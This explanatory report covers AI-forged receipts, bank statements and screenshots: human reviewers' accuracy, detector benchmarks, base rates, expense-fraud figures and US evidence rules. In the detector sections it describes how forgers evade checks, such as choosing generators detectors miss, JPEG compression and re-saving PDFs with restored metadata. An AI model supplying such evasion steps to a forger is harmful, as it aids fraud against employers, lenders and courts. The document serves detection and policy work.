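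Image generators that reason before they draw won't necessarily correct their own arithmetic errors. *Banana100* (2026), a study of repeated image copying, examined the reasoning summaries of Google's Nano Banana Pro. The model compares its finished picture with the request, but it tends to approve the picture confidently even when the two don't match at all.

A forger doesn't have to rely on the image generator to get the arithmetic right. He can work out the prices in a spreadsheet, give the generator the exact text, and check the image before he submits it. Adding up a receipt will therefore probably keep catching careless forgers for some time, but a correct total is little evidence that a receipt is genuine.

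### Loan reviewers who had no warning

The studies above asked people to judge authenticity or realism. Ren and colleagues set a task closer to ordinary work. They hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, and gave each one a fictitious applicant's forged bank statements, payslips and tax forms. They asked the freelancers to review the files as usual, check identity and income, and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity. The freelancers knew the work was for research but not that anyone had altered the files.

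The reviewers returned 132 judgements, all on forged files, and marked 115 files as clear. Ren and colleagues compared the reviewers' stated reasons with the genuine originals and found that 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) rested on something the forgers had changed. In 12 of these, the reviewer called the file suspicious. In the other two, the reviewer asked for more information because the account in a balance letter didn't match the accompanying brokerage statement.

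All 14 cases involved mismatched identifiers. In nine, an account number differed between parts of one document. In three, the same applicant had different taxpayer numbers on different forms. The other two were the balance letters.

None of the reviewers' complaints about appearance pointed to a real edit. On seven savings statements, reviewers correctly noticed the conflicting account numbers but also said that some transactions looked cropped or that the background looked inconsistent. The genuine statements had the same layout and shaded bands. Reviewers suspected three more files entirely because of genuine features: a large transfer from a matured certificate of deposit, an empty brokerage account, and tax-form amounts below one dollar that seemed to lack their leading digits.

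The study can't show that professionals in general miss nine forgeries in ten. It had only three reviewers, and each saw a different applicant, so nobody can separate a reviewer's skill from the difficulty of the package. One reviewer reported having mislabelled some results and changed 18 answers from suspicious to clear. The first author alone decided which concerns matched an edit. Reviewers received $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows one to four minutes per file, and the researchers didn't record how long anyone spent.

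The lack of genuine files is an even bigger gap, because we don't know how often reviewers would have called those suspicious. They called 15 of the 132 forged files (11%) suspicious. That label would be quite useful, with a likelihood ratio of 11, if they would have applied it to 1% of genuine files, but worthless if they would have applied it to 11%. The three mistaken suspicions show that ordinary financial records do sometimes look odd to a reviewer.

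Scoring reviewers file by file may also make them look worse than they are. A lender decides on an application as a whole, and one clear contradiction might be enough to stop it. Ren and colleagues pool the results for the three packages, so their figures don't show whether reviewers would have had at least one well-founded concern about every applicant.

### Checking whether records agree

Even with these limits, the loan study gives evidence about which contradictions people notice. Reviewers reported the contradiction in 9 of 23 cases where a file contradicted itself, and in 5 of 78 where it contradicted only another file in the application. They raised no well-founded concern about any of the 31 files without a contradiction, but these were mostly credit-card statements, so the type of document may explain part of the difference.

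The low figure for contradictions between files is not surprising, because to catch one a reviewer has to remember a number from one PDF while reading another, or write the numbers down. None of the three reported that the account on an applicant's payslips did not match the bank statements, although checking where the salary goes is an obvious way to test whether a job is real.

This suggests that checking whether figures and details agree is more useful than examining fonts. Within one document, a reviewer can add up the items, apply the tax rate, and check that the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equals the closing balance. Across documents, the reviewer can list every name, address, account number and taxpayer number side by side, and look for the payslip's net pay among the bank deposits. These checks don't depend on image quality, so they work equally well on an inpainted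 scan and an edited PDF.

Genuine applications can contain mismatches too, because honest applicants may have several accounts, move house, or receive statements that hide different digits of the same account number. The loan study did not measure how often genuine applications would fail such checks. A lender that rejected every mismatch would turn away honest people, so it is better to treat a mismatch as a reason to ask a question.

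Agreement between the documents is weaker evidence, because a careful forger can produce it. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend using consistency checks as one layer of verification, and confirming with the issuer when a decision depends on where a document came from.

### Does training help?

Training has modestly improved people's ability to detect AI-generated photographs. The most encouraging result comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 32 US government analysts judged 40 pictures of people, took a 30-minute lesson, and then judged 40 more. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't be mistaken for learning. Accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence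 interval 2.7 to 15.4 points).

Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. Accuracy on generated images rose by about 4 points, which could have been chance. The gain was therefore mainly a drop in false alarms, which were also the main problem with receipts. The lesson included real photographs with compression and focus flaws, and taught analysts that an oddity doesn't by itself mean an image is AI-generated.

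*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), a study of 184 participants, reports a gain of 3.7 points after a short training session, but the trained group became worse at recognising real faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of instruction and practice on faces from an older type of generator. Untrained people with ordinary abilities did worse than chance because the fake faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Training raised people with ordinary abilities only to chance. People with an exceptional memory for faces did better, reaching a hit rate of 64% after training.

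Gray and colleagues note that their method works only if the images contain visible flaws, which is a serious weakness when each new generator produces fewer of them. Kamali and colleagues used images from 2024 and tested analysts immediately after the lesson, so it isn't known how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to newer images.

Experience and practice without instruction seem to do little to improve accuracy. Before training, analysts with more than a year in digital forensics were no more accurate than those with less than a year, though both groups did better than analysts with no experience. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were 54% accurate on difficult images and showed limited improvement when they tried again. Participants in Tan and colleagues' test were no better on their last five images than on their first five.

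None of these experiments trained people on receipts, bank statements or screenshots. For receipts, Tan and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers what genuine wear looks like, which fits the result with the analysts. Lessons in comparing account numbers and adding up columns might stay useful longer, since they don't depend on flaws in a particular generator. Ren and colleagues propose a study that could start to test how useful such checks are, with more reviewers, genuine files mixed with forged ones, and some forgeries whose identifiers agree throughout.

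## Can software detect AI-forged documents and screenshots?

Software catches nearly all the forgeries from some generators and does no better than guessing on those from others. An overseer rarely knows which generator a forger used, so a detector's average score is a poor guide to its reliability on any one record. And when forgeries are rare, many of the records a detector flags are genuine, even if the detector is fairly accurate.

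### How detectors work

Traditional forensic programs compare one part of a picture with the rest. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise across a photograph, and JPEG, the usual format for photographs, compresses the picture in small square blocks. A patch pasted in from another picture often has different noise or traces of a different compression history. Other programs search for patches that appear twice, a sign that someone copied one part of the picture over another.

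TruFor, a leading program of this kind, combines a learned noise fingerprint with ordinary visual features to produce a map of suspicious pixels and a score for the whole image. DocTamper, trained on conventionally edited documents, also checks whether neighbouring characters match in typography and fine texture.

Inpainting leaves few such seams or duplicates, and Wu and colleagues add that the noise in the new patch closely resembles the noise around it.

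No single forensic test works on every type of edit. In *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 22 forensic tools on several collections of forged images and recorded which tool located each edit best. In one collection of spliced photographs, a compression tool was best for 75.7% of the images. In a collection of edited documents, it was best for 1.2%, and noise tools were best most often.

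Classifiers learn from thousands or millions of examples labelled as real or generated, and they don't need a watermark. Many generators enlarge a picture as they build it, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A classifier called NPR measures those patterns. Some newer classifiers train on real photographs paired with copies that a generator has encoded and rebuilt. Because both pictures show the same scene, the classifier has to learn the generator's traces instead of the subject.

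An overseer can also show the picture to a multimodal model and ask whether it is real. The part that processes images is designed to recognise content, and Tan, Huang and colleagues argue that it can't perceive misaligned compression blocks or odd noise. The model therefore judges mostly by what the picture shows. Yang and colleagues examined the explanations models gave when they mistook fabricated notices, receipts or screenshots for real ones. About 66% of the explanations cited a structured layout or template, and 61% the conventions of a screenshot or interface. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer, but forgers ask generators to imitate these same features.

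Programs that inspect PDFs read a file's fonts, metadata and revisions instead of its pixels. This information is exact, but someone still has to know what is normal for files from a particular bank or payroll company.

### Why methods built for photographs struggle with documents

Researchers developed most detectors using pictures of people, objects and landscapes. *TextFake* (2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three multimodal models on 20,000 text-rich images in 28 languages. The average accuracy of representative detectors fell from 86.7% on GenImage, a standard collection of mostly natural scenes, to 51.8% on the text-rich images. Guessing would give about 50% if half the images were real.

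That comparison can't isolate the effect of text, because the two collections also differ in their generators and types of picture. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Beyond Natural Images*. They had the same image models redraw 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, using the same settings. The average AUC of six detectors was about 7 points lower (on a scale of 100) on the documents. With each detector set to falsely flag 5% of real images, the best one, DDA, caught 72.7% of the redrawn ordinary photographs and 59.4% of the redrawn documents. So documents are harder, but probably not by enough to explain the whole drop in *TextFake*.

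Part of the reason is that most of a page is blank, which gives a detector little to measure. An ordinary photograph has texture nearly everywhere, and a generator can leave traces in all of it. Many detectors examine only a crop from the centre of the image, which on a receipt may be mostly white paper. Fu and colleagues scored 25 crops from each image and found that the gap between the scores of the most suspicious crop and the central one was larger for documents than for photographs.

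Dense text gives detectors more evidence, but it also lowers their scores. *TextFake* found that detectors became less accurate as text became denser, and Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern for several detectors at the usual cut-off score of 0.5. But when they chose a separate cut-off for each density, four of the five detectors did better on dense text than on blank areas. DDA's hit rate, for example, rose from 44.6% to 63.1%. To keep false alarms at 5%, a detector called B-Free needed a cut-off of 0.78 on areas without text and only 0.21 on the densest text. At the usual cut-off, it would miss many fakes on dense text that still scored higher than most genuine pages.

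Programs that locate edited pixels have a similar problem. In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them, without retraining, on eight collections of documents and other text images. The programs were often reasonably good at ranking forged pixels above genuine ones, with AUCs of 0.76 or more, but at a cut-off of 0.5 they correctly marked almost none of the forged areas. The forged part of a document covered 0.27% to 4.17% of the image, whereas edits in the usual collections of photographs cover 10% to 30%.

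In some of the more promising cases, Zhao and colleagues recovered 39% to 55% of the performance lost to the bad cut-off by choosing a new one using just ten images from the collection. But to do the same, an employer needs examples that resemble the forgeries it will receive. Zhao and colleagues also say that all eight collections predate generative editing, although one includes identity cards with AI face swaps and AI-replaced text. Their results therefore mostly describe conventional forgery, which should be easier to detect.

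### Small AI edits

For their AIForge-Doc benchmark, Wu and colleagues ran three detectors on 812 receipts and forms, each with one field altered by AI inpainting, and on the 812 originals.

| Detector | AUC on AI-inpainted documents | AUC cited for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 0.96 on edited photographs |
| DocTamper | 0.563 | 0.98 on its own test documents |
| GPT-4o, asked whether anyone had altered a number | 0.509 | none |

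TruFor's decline has at least two possible causes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the test changed both the type of picture and the type of edit. The figure of 0.96 is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues attribute it to TruFor's developers, but *Venus-DeFakerOne* reports an AUC of only 0.594 for TruFor on the same collection, NIST16. There is good evidence that TruFor is unreliable on inpainted documents, but not that AI editing caused the 21-point drop.

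DocTamper's decline is easier to interpret because both tests used documents. Its developers trained it to find the breaks in texture and typography that copying and pasting leaves, but inpainting seems to leave few of them. The area it marked as forged barely overlapped the area that had been edited.

TruFor usually scored altered pixels higher than untouched ones, with a pixel-level AUC of 0.916, but it was bad at turning these scores into a verdict on the whole document. Wu and colleagues think that recalibrating it might close much of the gap. Its performance also seems to depend on which inpainting tool made the edit. TruFor's AUC was 0.778 on edits by Google's Gemini and 0.521 on edits by Ideogram, though the Ideogram figure is based on only 85 forgeries.

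Zhao's and Wu's teams both have ties to Scam AI. But Fu's team, who work at Chinese universities and the search company Baidu, also found that detectors often fail on AI-edited documents.

### Accuracy varies widely between generators

Fu and colleagues built a larger benchmark, AIGDoc, with 27,000 generated or edited documents from 13 image models. Each test contained equal numbers of real and fake images, so guessing would be right half the time. PROBE, the best of nine existing detectors, averaged 70.2% accuracy.

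They then built their own detector in two steps. First, they made a classifier examine the part of each image with the densest text instead of the centre, which raised its average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.1%. Then they trained it on 46,000 photographs of documents and their rebuilt copies instead of ordinary photographs, which raised the average to 85.3%. So some of the weakness comes from how developers have trained detectors, which they can fix.

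The averages hide large differences, as a selection of the results shows.

| Forgery | PROBE | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Generated whole by Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| Generated whole by GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Generated whole by Nano Banana 2 | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Photographed document edited by FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
| Photographed document edited by Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
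| Electronic document edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Electronic document edited by Nano Banana 2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |

A forger can choose the generator, and will presumably choose one whose output evades detection. Even the detector trained on documents was right only 50% to 61% of the time against Nano Banana 2. The electronic documents in the last two rows are images that never passed through a camera. Most existing detectors did no better than guessing on them, and several did much worse. The document-trained detector learned from photographed pages, so a gap in its training may partly explain these results.

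Yang and colleagues compared types of detector on their 600 images from GPT-Image-2 and measured false alarms on 450 real images. They limited false alarms to 5%, because a detector that often flags real images is of little use. Under that limit, 15 multimodal models caught 10.5% of the fakes on average, three free detectors caught less than 5%, and three commercial services caught 57.6%.

Multimodal models had a low average, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% of the fakes with about 4% false alarms, which beats two of the three commercial services. A small Llama model flagged 86% of the fakes but also 80% of the real images, and it caught no fakes once the researchers applied the 5% limit on false alarms. They made detectors stricter if they exceeded the limit but didn't loosen those already below it, so the averages may slightly understate what the more cautious detectors can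 do. GPT-5.4, for instance, caught 11.5% with 2.4% false alarms and might have caught more at 5%.

### Screenshots

A direct screenshot has no camera noise or paper texture, so a forensic program has less to compare. Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes 100 fabricated social media pages, chat windows and web pages. The multimodal models, using their own cut-offs, recognised an average of 23% of these as AI-generated. The best commercial service, Hive AI, caught 67% of them, compared with 75% across the whole benchmark.

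*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures for one detector, NPR. The test set had about 6,100 images from GPT-Image-2 and 6,000 real ones, divided among interface screenshots, receipts, tables and three kinds of poster or chart. NPR caught 81% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 3% of the real images, for an overall accuracy of 89%. It missed nearly all the fake tables, so it must have caught roughly 97% of the other fakes, including most of the screenshots. The other four specialised detectors caught between 8% and 17% of the fakes.

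However, NPR's hit rate fell to nearly zero in all six categories when the researchers saved the images as moderately compressed JPEGs. Websites and messaging apps often compress pictures this way, and a forger can do it in seconds.

File format may also have inflated NPR's original score. The generated images were PNG files, which lose no detail, but some of the real ones, including the interface screenshots, were JPEGs. NPR may have been separating PNGs from JPEGs to some extent. Phones and computers commonly save screenshots as PNGs, so NPR could do worse on genuine screenshots in that format.

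Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a general multimodal model. It detected 61% of the fake interface screenshots and flagged only 5 of the 1,000 real ones, a good result for a model that had not been trained for the task. However, the real screenshots came from a collection of mobile apps published in 2020, and their dated designs might have made them easier to recognise as real.

All these tests used screenshots that a model generated entirely. If someone edits a web page in the browser and then takes a screenshot, the image contains no generated pixels for an AI-image detector to find.

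### The most favourable result

*Venus-DeFakerOne* describes a detector from Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, that does much better than most. DeFakerOne combines a multimodal model with a program that marks altered regions. Its developers trained it on 12.5 million images, including more than 2 million private examples of real-world documents. They report 95.77% accuracy on images from GPT-Image-2, compared with less than 51% for several earlier detectors.

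That figure comes from a test of only 71 images, so DeFakerOne got 68 right. Roughly 14 of the 71, about a fifth, were documents. The paper describes how DeFakerOne's developers generated these images but mentions no genuine ones. The test therefore seems to have measured how many fakes DeFakerOne caught, but not how often it mistakes genuine images for fakes.

DeFakerOne's results on older collections of edited documents and text images are stronger evidence. DeFakerOne averaged 87.4% across seven of them, compared with 62.4% for the next best detector. Some of this advantage comes from its training data, which included examples from several of the same collections. It was correct about 99.6% of the time on DocTamper's main test set but only 54.9% of the time on Tampered IC13, a collection of photographed signs and other text in everyday scenes.

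The developers also trained versions on one type of image at a time. On the documents in a mixed test, the version trained only on documents was 89.5% accurate, compared with 13.9% for the version trained only on wholly generated images. Together with the gains that Fu and colleagues report, this is good evidence that detectors need to learn from documents. Compression also reduced DeFakerOne's accuracy, but much less than NPR's. On the same mixed test, DeFakerOne's accuracy fell from 91.8% on clean images to an average of 76% on JPEG-compressed ones.

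### New generators

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the fakes in its training data from the real images, and many of those differences may be specific to a few generators. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* measured how much this reduces accuracy. The researchers trained a detector, DS-Net, on fakes from five generators and had it sort images into genuine, wholly generated and partly edited. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

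DS-Net was 93.2% accurate on new images from the generators it had trained on. Its accuracy was no different on new types of document, but fell to 80.8% on images from new generators. On forgeries that people made by hand with four commercial apps, accuracy was 61.7%, and DS-Net could rarely locate the edited text. The researchers suggest that these apps use private generators, which nobody outside the company can train on, and that the apps' own processing hides the traces.

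Developers can retrain a detector when a new generator appears. Ant Group has automated some of this work with an AI agent that runs new image models and adds their output to the training data. But retraining takes time and access to the generator, and a forger needs only one tool that the detector wasn't trained on. An overseer who is offered a detector with 95% accuracy should therefore ask which generators the test included and whether any were missing from the training data.

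### Comparing a PDF with its issuer's other files

Inspecting a PDF's structure avoids some of these problems because the evidence doesn't depend on generated pixels. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* describes a program for checking French sick-leave certificates. The program first scans genuine files from one issuer, such as an online medical platform, and records their fonts, the software that wrote them, the number of revisions and where their QR codes lead. It then checks whether a submitted certificate differs from those files.

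The comparison matters because genuine files can look suspicious on their own. For example, one issuer in the experiment normally used software that was on a general list of editing tools. When the researchers applied generic rules without a record of each issuer's habits, every file got the same score, genuine or forged.

With that record, the program flagged all 300 forgeries made with five fairly simple techniques and none of the 60 genuine files. Some of these forgers had restored the original metadata, but the program detected an unfamiliar font or a missing QR code. It missed all 60 forgeries made with a sixth technique, in which the forger rewrote the date in a font already on the page, re-saved the whole file and restored the metadata.

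These counts are less informative than they look, because the program applies fixed rules and so gave the same verdict on every forgery made with a given technique. In effect, the researchers tested six techniques and the program caught five. They also made the files themselves, for two invented issuers. The coding agents that Ren and colleagues used to forge bank statements kept the issuers' fonts, so a forger who used such an agent and was careful with metadata might evade the program.

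The method shows that routine edits to a PDF can leave exact, checkable evidence. To use it, an overseer needs genuine files from each issuer and has to update the record when an issuer changes its software. The overseer also needs the original PDF, since a scan, photograph or screenshot doesn't preserve the PDF's structure.

### What a flag means when forgeries are rare

Suppose that a lender receives 10,000 documents and that 1% of them, or 100, are forgeries. The lender uses a detector with a 57.6% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, which matches the average of the commercial services under Yang and colleagues' limit. The detector flags about 58 forgeries. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine documents, which is 495. The share of flagged documents that are forgeries is

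$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.576}{0.01 \times 0.576 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.10$$

Only about one flag in ten is correct. The detector catches most forgeries and wrongly flags only a small fraction of genuine documents, but genuine documents outnumber forgeries 99 to 1, so most of the documents it flags are genuine.

A lower false-alarm rate helps more than a higher hit rate. Hive AI, the best commercial service in the benchmark, caught 75.2% of the fakes with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

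| Per 10,000 documents, 100 of them forged | Average commercial service | Hive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries flagged | 58 | 75 |
| Forgeries missed | 42 | 25 |
| Genuine documents flagged | 495 | 89 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 46% |

The 46% is uncertain because Hive's false-alarm rate comes from only 4 mistakes in 450 real images. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.3%, which would put the share of correct flags somewhere between a quarter and three quarters.

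The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common forgery is. At a 1% forgery rate, a lender that rejected every applicant Hive flagged would turn away more honest people than forgers. If the lender ran the detectors only on applications that already looked suspicious, and 10% of those documents were forgeries, 56% of the average service's flags and 90% of Hive's would be correct. A flag is therefore more useful as a second piece of evidence than as a first screen. Yang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone of fabrication based on a detector alone.

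Passing the check makes a document slightly more trustworthy. In the example, the chance that an unflagged document is a forgery falls from 1% to about 0.4% with the average service and 0.3% with Hive. Those figures assume that forgers generate whole images with GPT-Image-2, as in the benchmark. If they instead change one number on a genuine receipt with a tool the detector can't recognise, the hit rate may be no higher than the false-alarm rate, in which case passing the check would leave the chance at 1%.

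## Who has submitted AI forgeries, and how have employers and courts responded?

Employees have submitted AI-generated receipts to employers, and litigants have filed AI-generated videos and altered pictures in court. Employers have responded mostly by checking claims against other records. American courts still use authentication rules that predate generative AI, and the committee responsible for those rules has debated since 2023 whether to add a new one.

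### Fake receipts in expense claims

The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. In March 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator, AI-generated receipts made up 0% of the fraudulent documents that AppZen flagged. The share was about 14% that September, according to ICAEW, and 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The last figure is based on 1,471 fake receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. The employees claimed $148,143 in total, or about $100 per receipt and $850 per company.

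The headline misdescribes AppZen's 70.8% figure, which is a share of the documents that one vendor caught. The figure excludes forgeries the software missed and fraud that uses a genuine receipt, such as claiming a private dinner as a business expense.

The rising share also does not show how much total fraud has grown. The May figures imply that AppZen flagged about 2,080 fraudulent documents, of which about 610 were not AI-generated. If it flagged the same total in September, about 290 of those were AI-generated, and AI has since largely replaced older methods of forgery. If the number of other fakes instead stayed at 610, AI receipts rose from about 100 to 1,471, and the total almost tripled. AppZen's software may also have become better at recognising AI images.

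AI-generated receipts averaged roughly $100 each, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates. Accounting Today, the source of PYMNTS's figures, suggests that employees choose small sums to stay below their companies' limit for automatic approval. Another possible reason is that AI has made forging easy enough to be worthwhile for small claims.

In June 2026, Emburse, another expense software company, reported that 40% of US employees in a survey it commissioned had used AI to make a fake receipt. According to PYMNTS, 19% invented a purchase, 15% inflated a real one and 6% recreated a lost receipt. PYMNTS presents these as shares of the employees who had made fakes, but they add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of everyone surveyed. The 6% also made forgeries, although the expenses they claimed may have been real.

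The survey's 40% is hard to reconcile with AppZen's count. If the 174 companies averaged 1,000 employees, the 745 people caught would be only 0.4% of the workforce. Some of the gap must come from forgeries AppZen missed, and some must arise because the survey covered anyone who had ever made a fake, while AppZen counted only people who submitted one during a particular period. Respondents may also have interpreted "fake" loosely. Both companies sell protection against expense fraud, so the survey is better evidence that the practice isn't rare than of how common it is.

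Press reports also mention that the finance company Ramp flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. That total counts invoices whether or not they were made with AI.

### How employers have responded

Some accountants doubt that AI receipts pose much threat to a careful reviewer. Ian Pay, who leads ICAEW's work on data analytics and technology, said in November 2025 that he had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". He thinks that generators make the wear on receipts too even, and he recommends checking the usual details, such as tax and store numbers. A month earlier, however, Chris Juneau of the expense software company SAP Concur said that his company advises its customers, "Do not trust your eyes".

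The evidence favours Juneau on judging forgeries by appearance, since people did no better than chance at spotting GPT-Image-2's edits in the side-by-side test by Wu and colleagues. Pay was speaking before OpenAI released that model, and reviewers can't count the forgeries they missed. Pay's advice to check the contents is sounder. But he also says that companies are only really in trouble if they approve claims without checking them, and some small claims are approved automatically.

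The Business Fraud Alliance, a British group, suggests looking for totals that repeatedly fall just below a limit. But an employee who submits two fakes, the average in AppZen's figures, doesn't leave much of a pattern to find.

Employers can also compare each receipt with a card transaction, a check that doesn't depend on how good the forgery looks. Software still catches many wholly generated images, so PYMNTS exaggerates when it calls card matching "the only defense left" on the grounds that an AI-generated receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image. Matching won't help with cash purchases, and an employer usually can't see transactions on an employee's personal card. Some employers are also testing receipts that merchants send to them directly.

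Emburse also recommends reimbursing people faster. In its survey, 51% of US respondents had paid overdraft fees, late charges or card interest while waiting for their money. The lawyer Misty Marris told Fox Business, in *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, that submitting fake receipts is a valid reason for dismissal and could lead to criminal charges.

### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

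In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, the plaintiffs in a California civil case, asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. They filed videos, photographs and pictures of group chats as evidence. eDiscovery Today reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected generative AI in nine of the exhibits.

The plaintiffs filed two videos that supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas speaking. The judge concluded that both were deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made imitations. The plaintiffs had also filed what appeared to be a real recording of Haas, so the judge could compare them. In the suspect videos, the speaker had a different accent and rhythm, showed little expression and didn't pause where a person would. The footage also looped, and the lips didn't match the words.

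Somebody had added a man to the Ring security camera pictures in another exhibit; he was in colour, but the background was black and white. The judge was less specific about two exhibits that purported to show group chats, which she called products of generative AI "or, at least, ... materially altered".

Maridol Mendones tried to blame Haas for the video testimonial. The judge replied that, if the video's metadata was right, it was recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the real recording, because people can generate videos on a website without any AI built into their phones.

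In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits. They contested her tentative ruling but didn't attend the hearing on September 9, 2025, where she ended their case with a "terminating sanction". She decided against referring them for criminal prosecution because she considered it both too severe and "not sufficiently remedial".

She also doubted other exhibits but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them. The forgeries she identified were crude enough for her to notice without an expert. In the Rossbach case, it took an expert and a hearing to expose one fake picture of text messages. The forgeries that courts catch are therefore probably cruder than forgeries in general.

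### Forgeries that courts may not notice

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government false audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and no reason appears on the court docket. The fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

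Less is known about forged documents. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the US Department of Justice is preparing to survey administrative law judges, who decide disputes within government agencies. Many people who appear before them have no lawyer. Kira Antell, an official at the department, said that people seeking disability or veterans' benefits might use AI, or just Microsoft Word, to create false reports. The survey should help show whether this happens often and whether the forger's choice of tool matters to the judges.

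### How American courts authenticate a record

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a record to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that the record is genuine. If it meets this low standard and no other rule excludes it, the jury sees it and decides whether to believe it.

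Testimony from someone with knowledge of a record is usually enough to get it before a jury. For example, a woman who offers a screenshot of threatening messages can testify that her manager sent them to her. The jury will then normally see the screenshot, even if the manager has good reason to call it fake.

Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person's written certificate can authenticate a system's output, such as the log of an electronic door lock, without a live witness. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file if the person certifies that the copy matches the original. This is usually done by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if any part of a file changes.

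A matching hash rules out changes made after the original was hashed, but a perfect copy of a phone includes any AI-generated screenshot saved on it. The official note to Rule 902(13) likewise says that a certificate under the rule doesn't prevent the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable.

### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has drafted an additional test for AI forgeries, called Rule 901(c). A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party does so, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

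If the manager merely says that the screenshot is fake, the ordinary low standard still applies. But he might produce a full copy of the messages on his own phone, which doesn't include the conversation, and show that her screenshot is timestamped before he had that phone number. A judge could find this sufficient, which would require her to prove that the screenshot was probably authentic, perhaps by producing her phone or the messaging company's records. If she succeeded, the jury would see the screenshot, and the manager could still argue that it was fake.

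The testimony of the woman with the screenshot would ordinarily not be enough on its own at the second step. The committee explains in its draft note that a person with knowledge may honestly mistake a deepfake for the real thing. That reasoning makes more sense for a witness who recognises a face in a video than for her, since she should know whether she received the messages. The worry in her case is that she might be lying, which courts have always had to consider.

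Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa reports eight, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the history of who held the file, and outside evidence that contradicts the item. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what someone can see or hear in the item, which fits the evidence that people judge AI forgeries poorly by eye. But some of the facts would be weak evidence on their own. Messaging apps often strip metadata from genuine pictures, and the list also includes using generative AI, which plenty of honest people do.

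Committee members and guests disagreed about whether the first step would be too hard or too easy. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could satisfy it if AI forgeries are undetectable. Capra replied that a challenger could point to other signs, such as the device a file came from. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, suggested that a criminal defendant might satisfy it just by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that a judge would have to find such evidence sufficient and that a bare claim would not be enough.

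Another problem is that the rule's current draft covers only generative AI. An earlier version, which the committee considered in November 2024, covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. A screenshot made by editing a web page in a browser would fall outside the current draft, even if it looked identical to a generated one. Someone who knows he never wrote a message may not know which tool somebody used to fake it.

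Capra defends the limit by arguing that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect than other forgeries, and that a broader rule would disturb settled law, such as the law on social media evidence. Both are reasons for caution, though neither helps a challenger who can show that a record is false but not how it was made.

### Is a new rule needed now?

At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee discussed whether to publish the draft for public comment. Opponents argued that judges have long dealt with forgery, that submitting false evidence is already a crime, and that few courts have had to address deepfakes. Shapiro added that a special rule might encourage parties to make more deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts. She also thought the technology might be very different in two years.

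Judges can already reject unsupported claims. In October 2026, internetcases' *Posts tagged with "AI"* reported an Iowa Supreme Court ruling that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake isn't enough to keep it out of evidence. Judge Kolakowski needed no new rule to end the Mendones case. Existing rules work reasonably well once someone has good evidence of forgery and a judge is willing to act on it.

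Supporters of a new rule are more concerned about cases where a credible challenge leaves it unclear whether evidence is authentic. In a federal case from Virginia, the court held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite such a challenge. Capra says the draft rule would change that result. The Federal Public Defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft before the problem became common.

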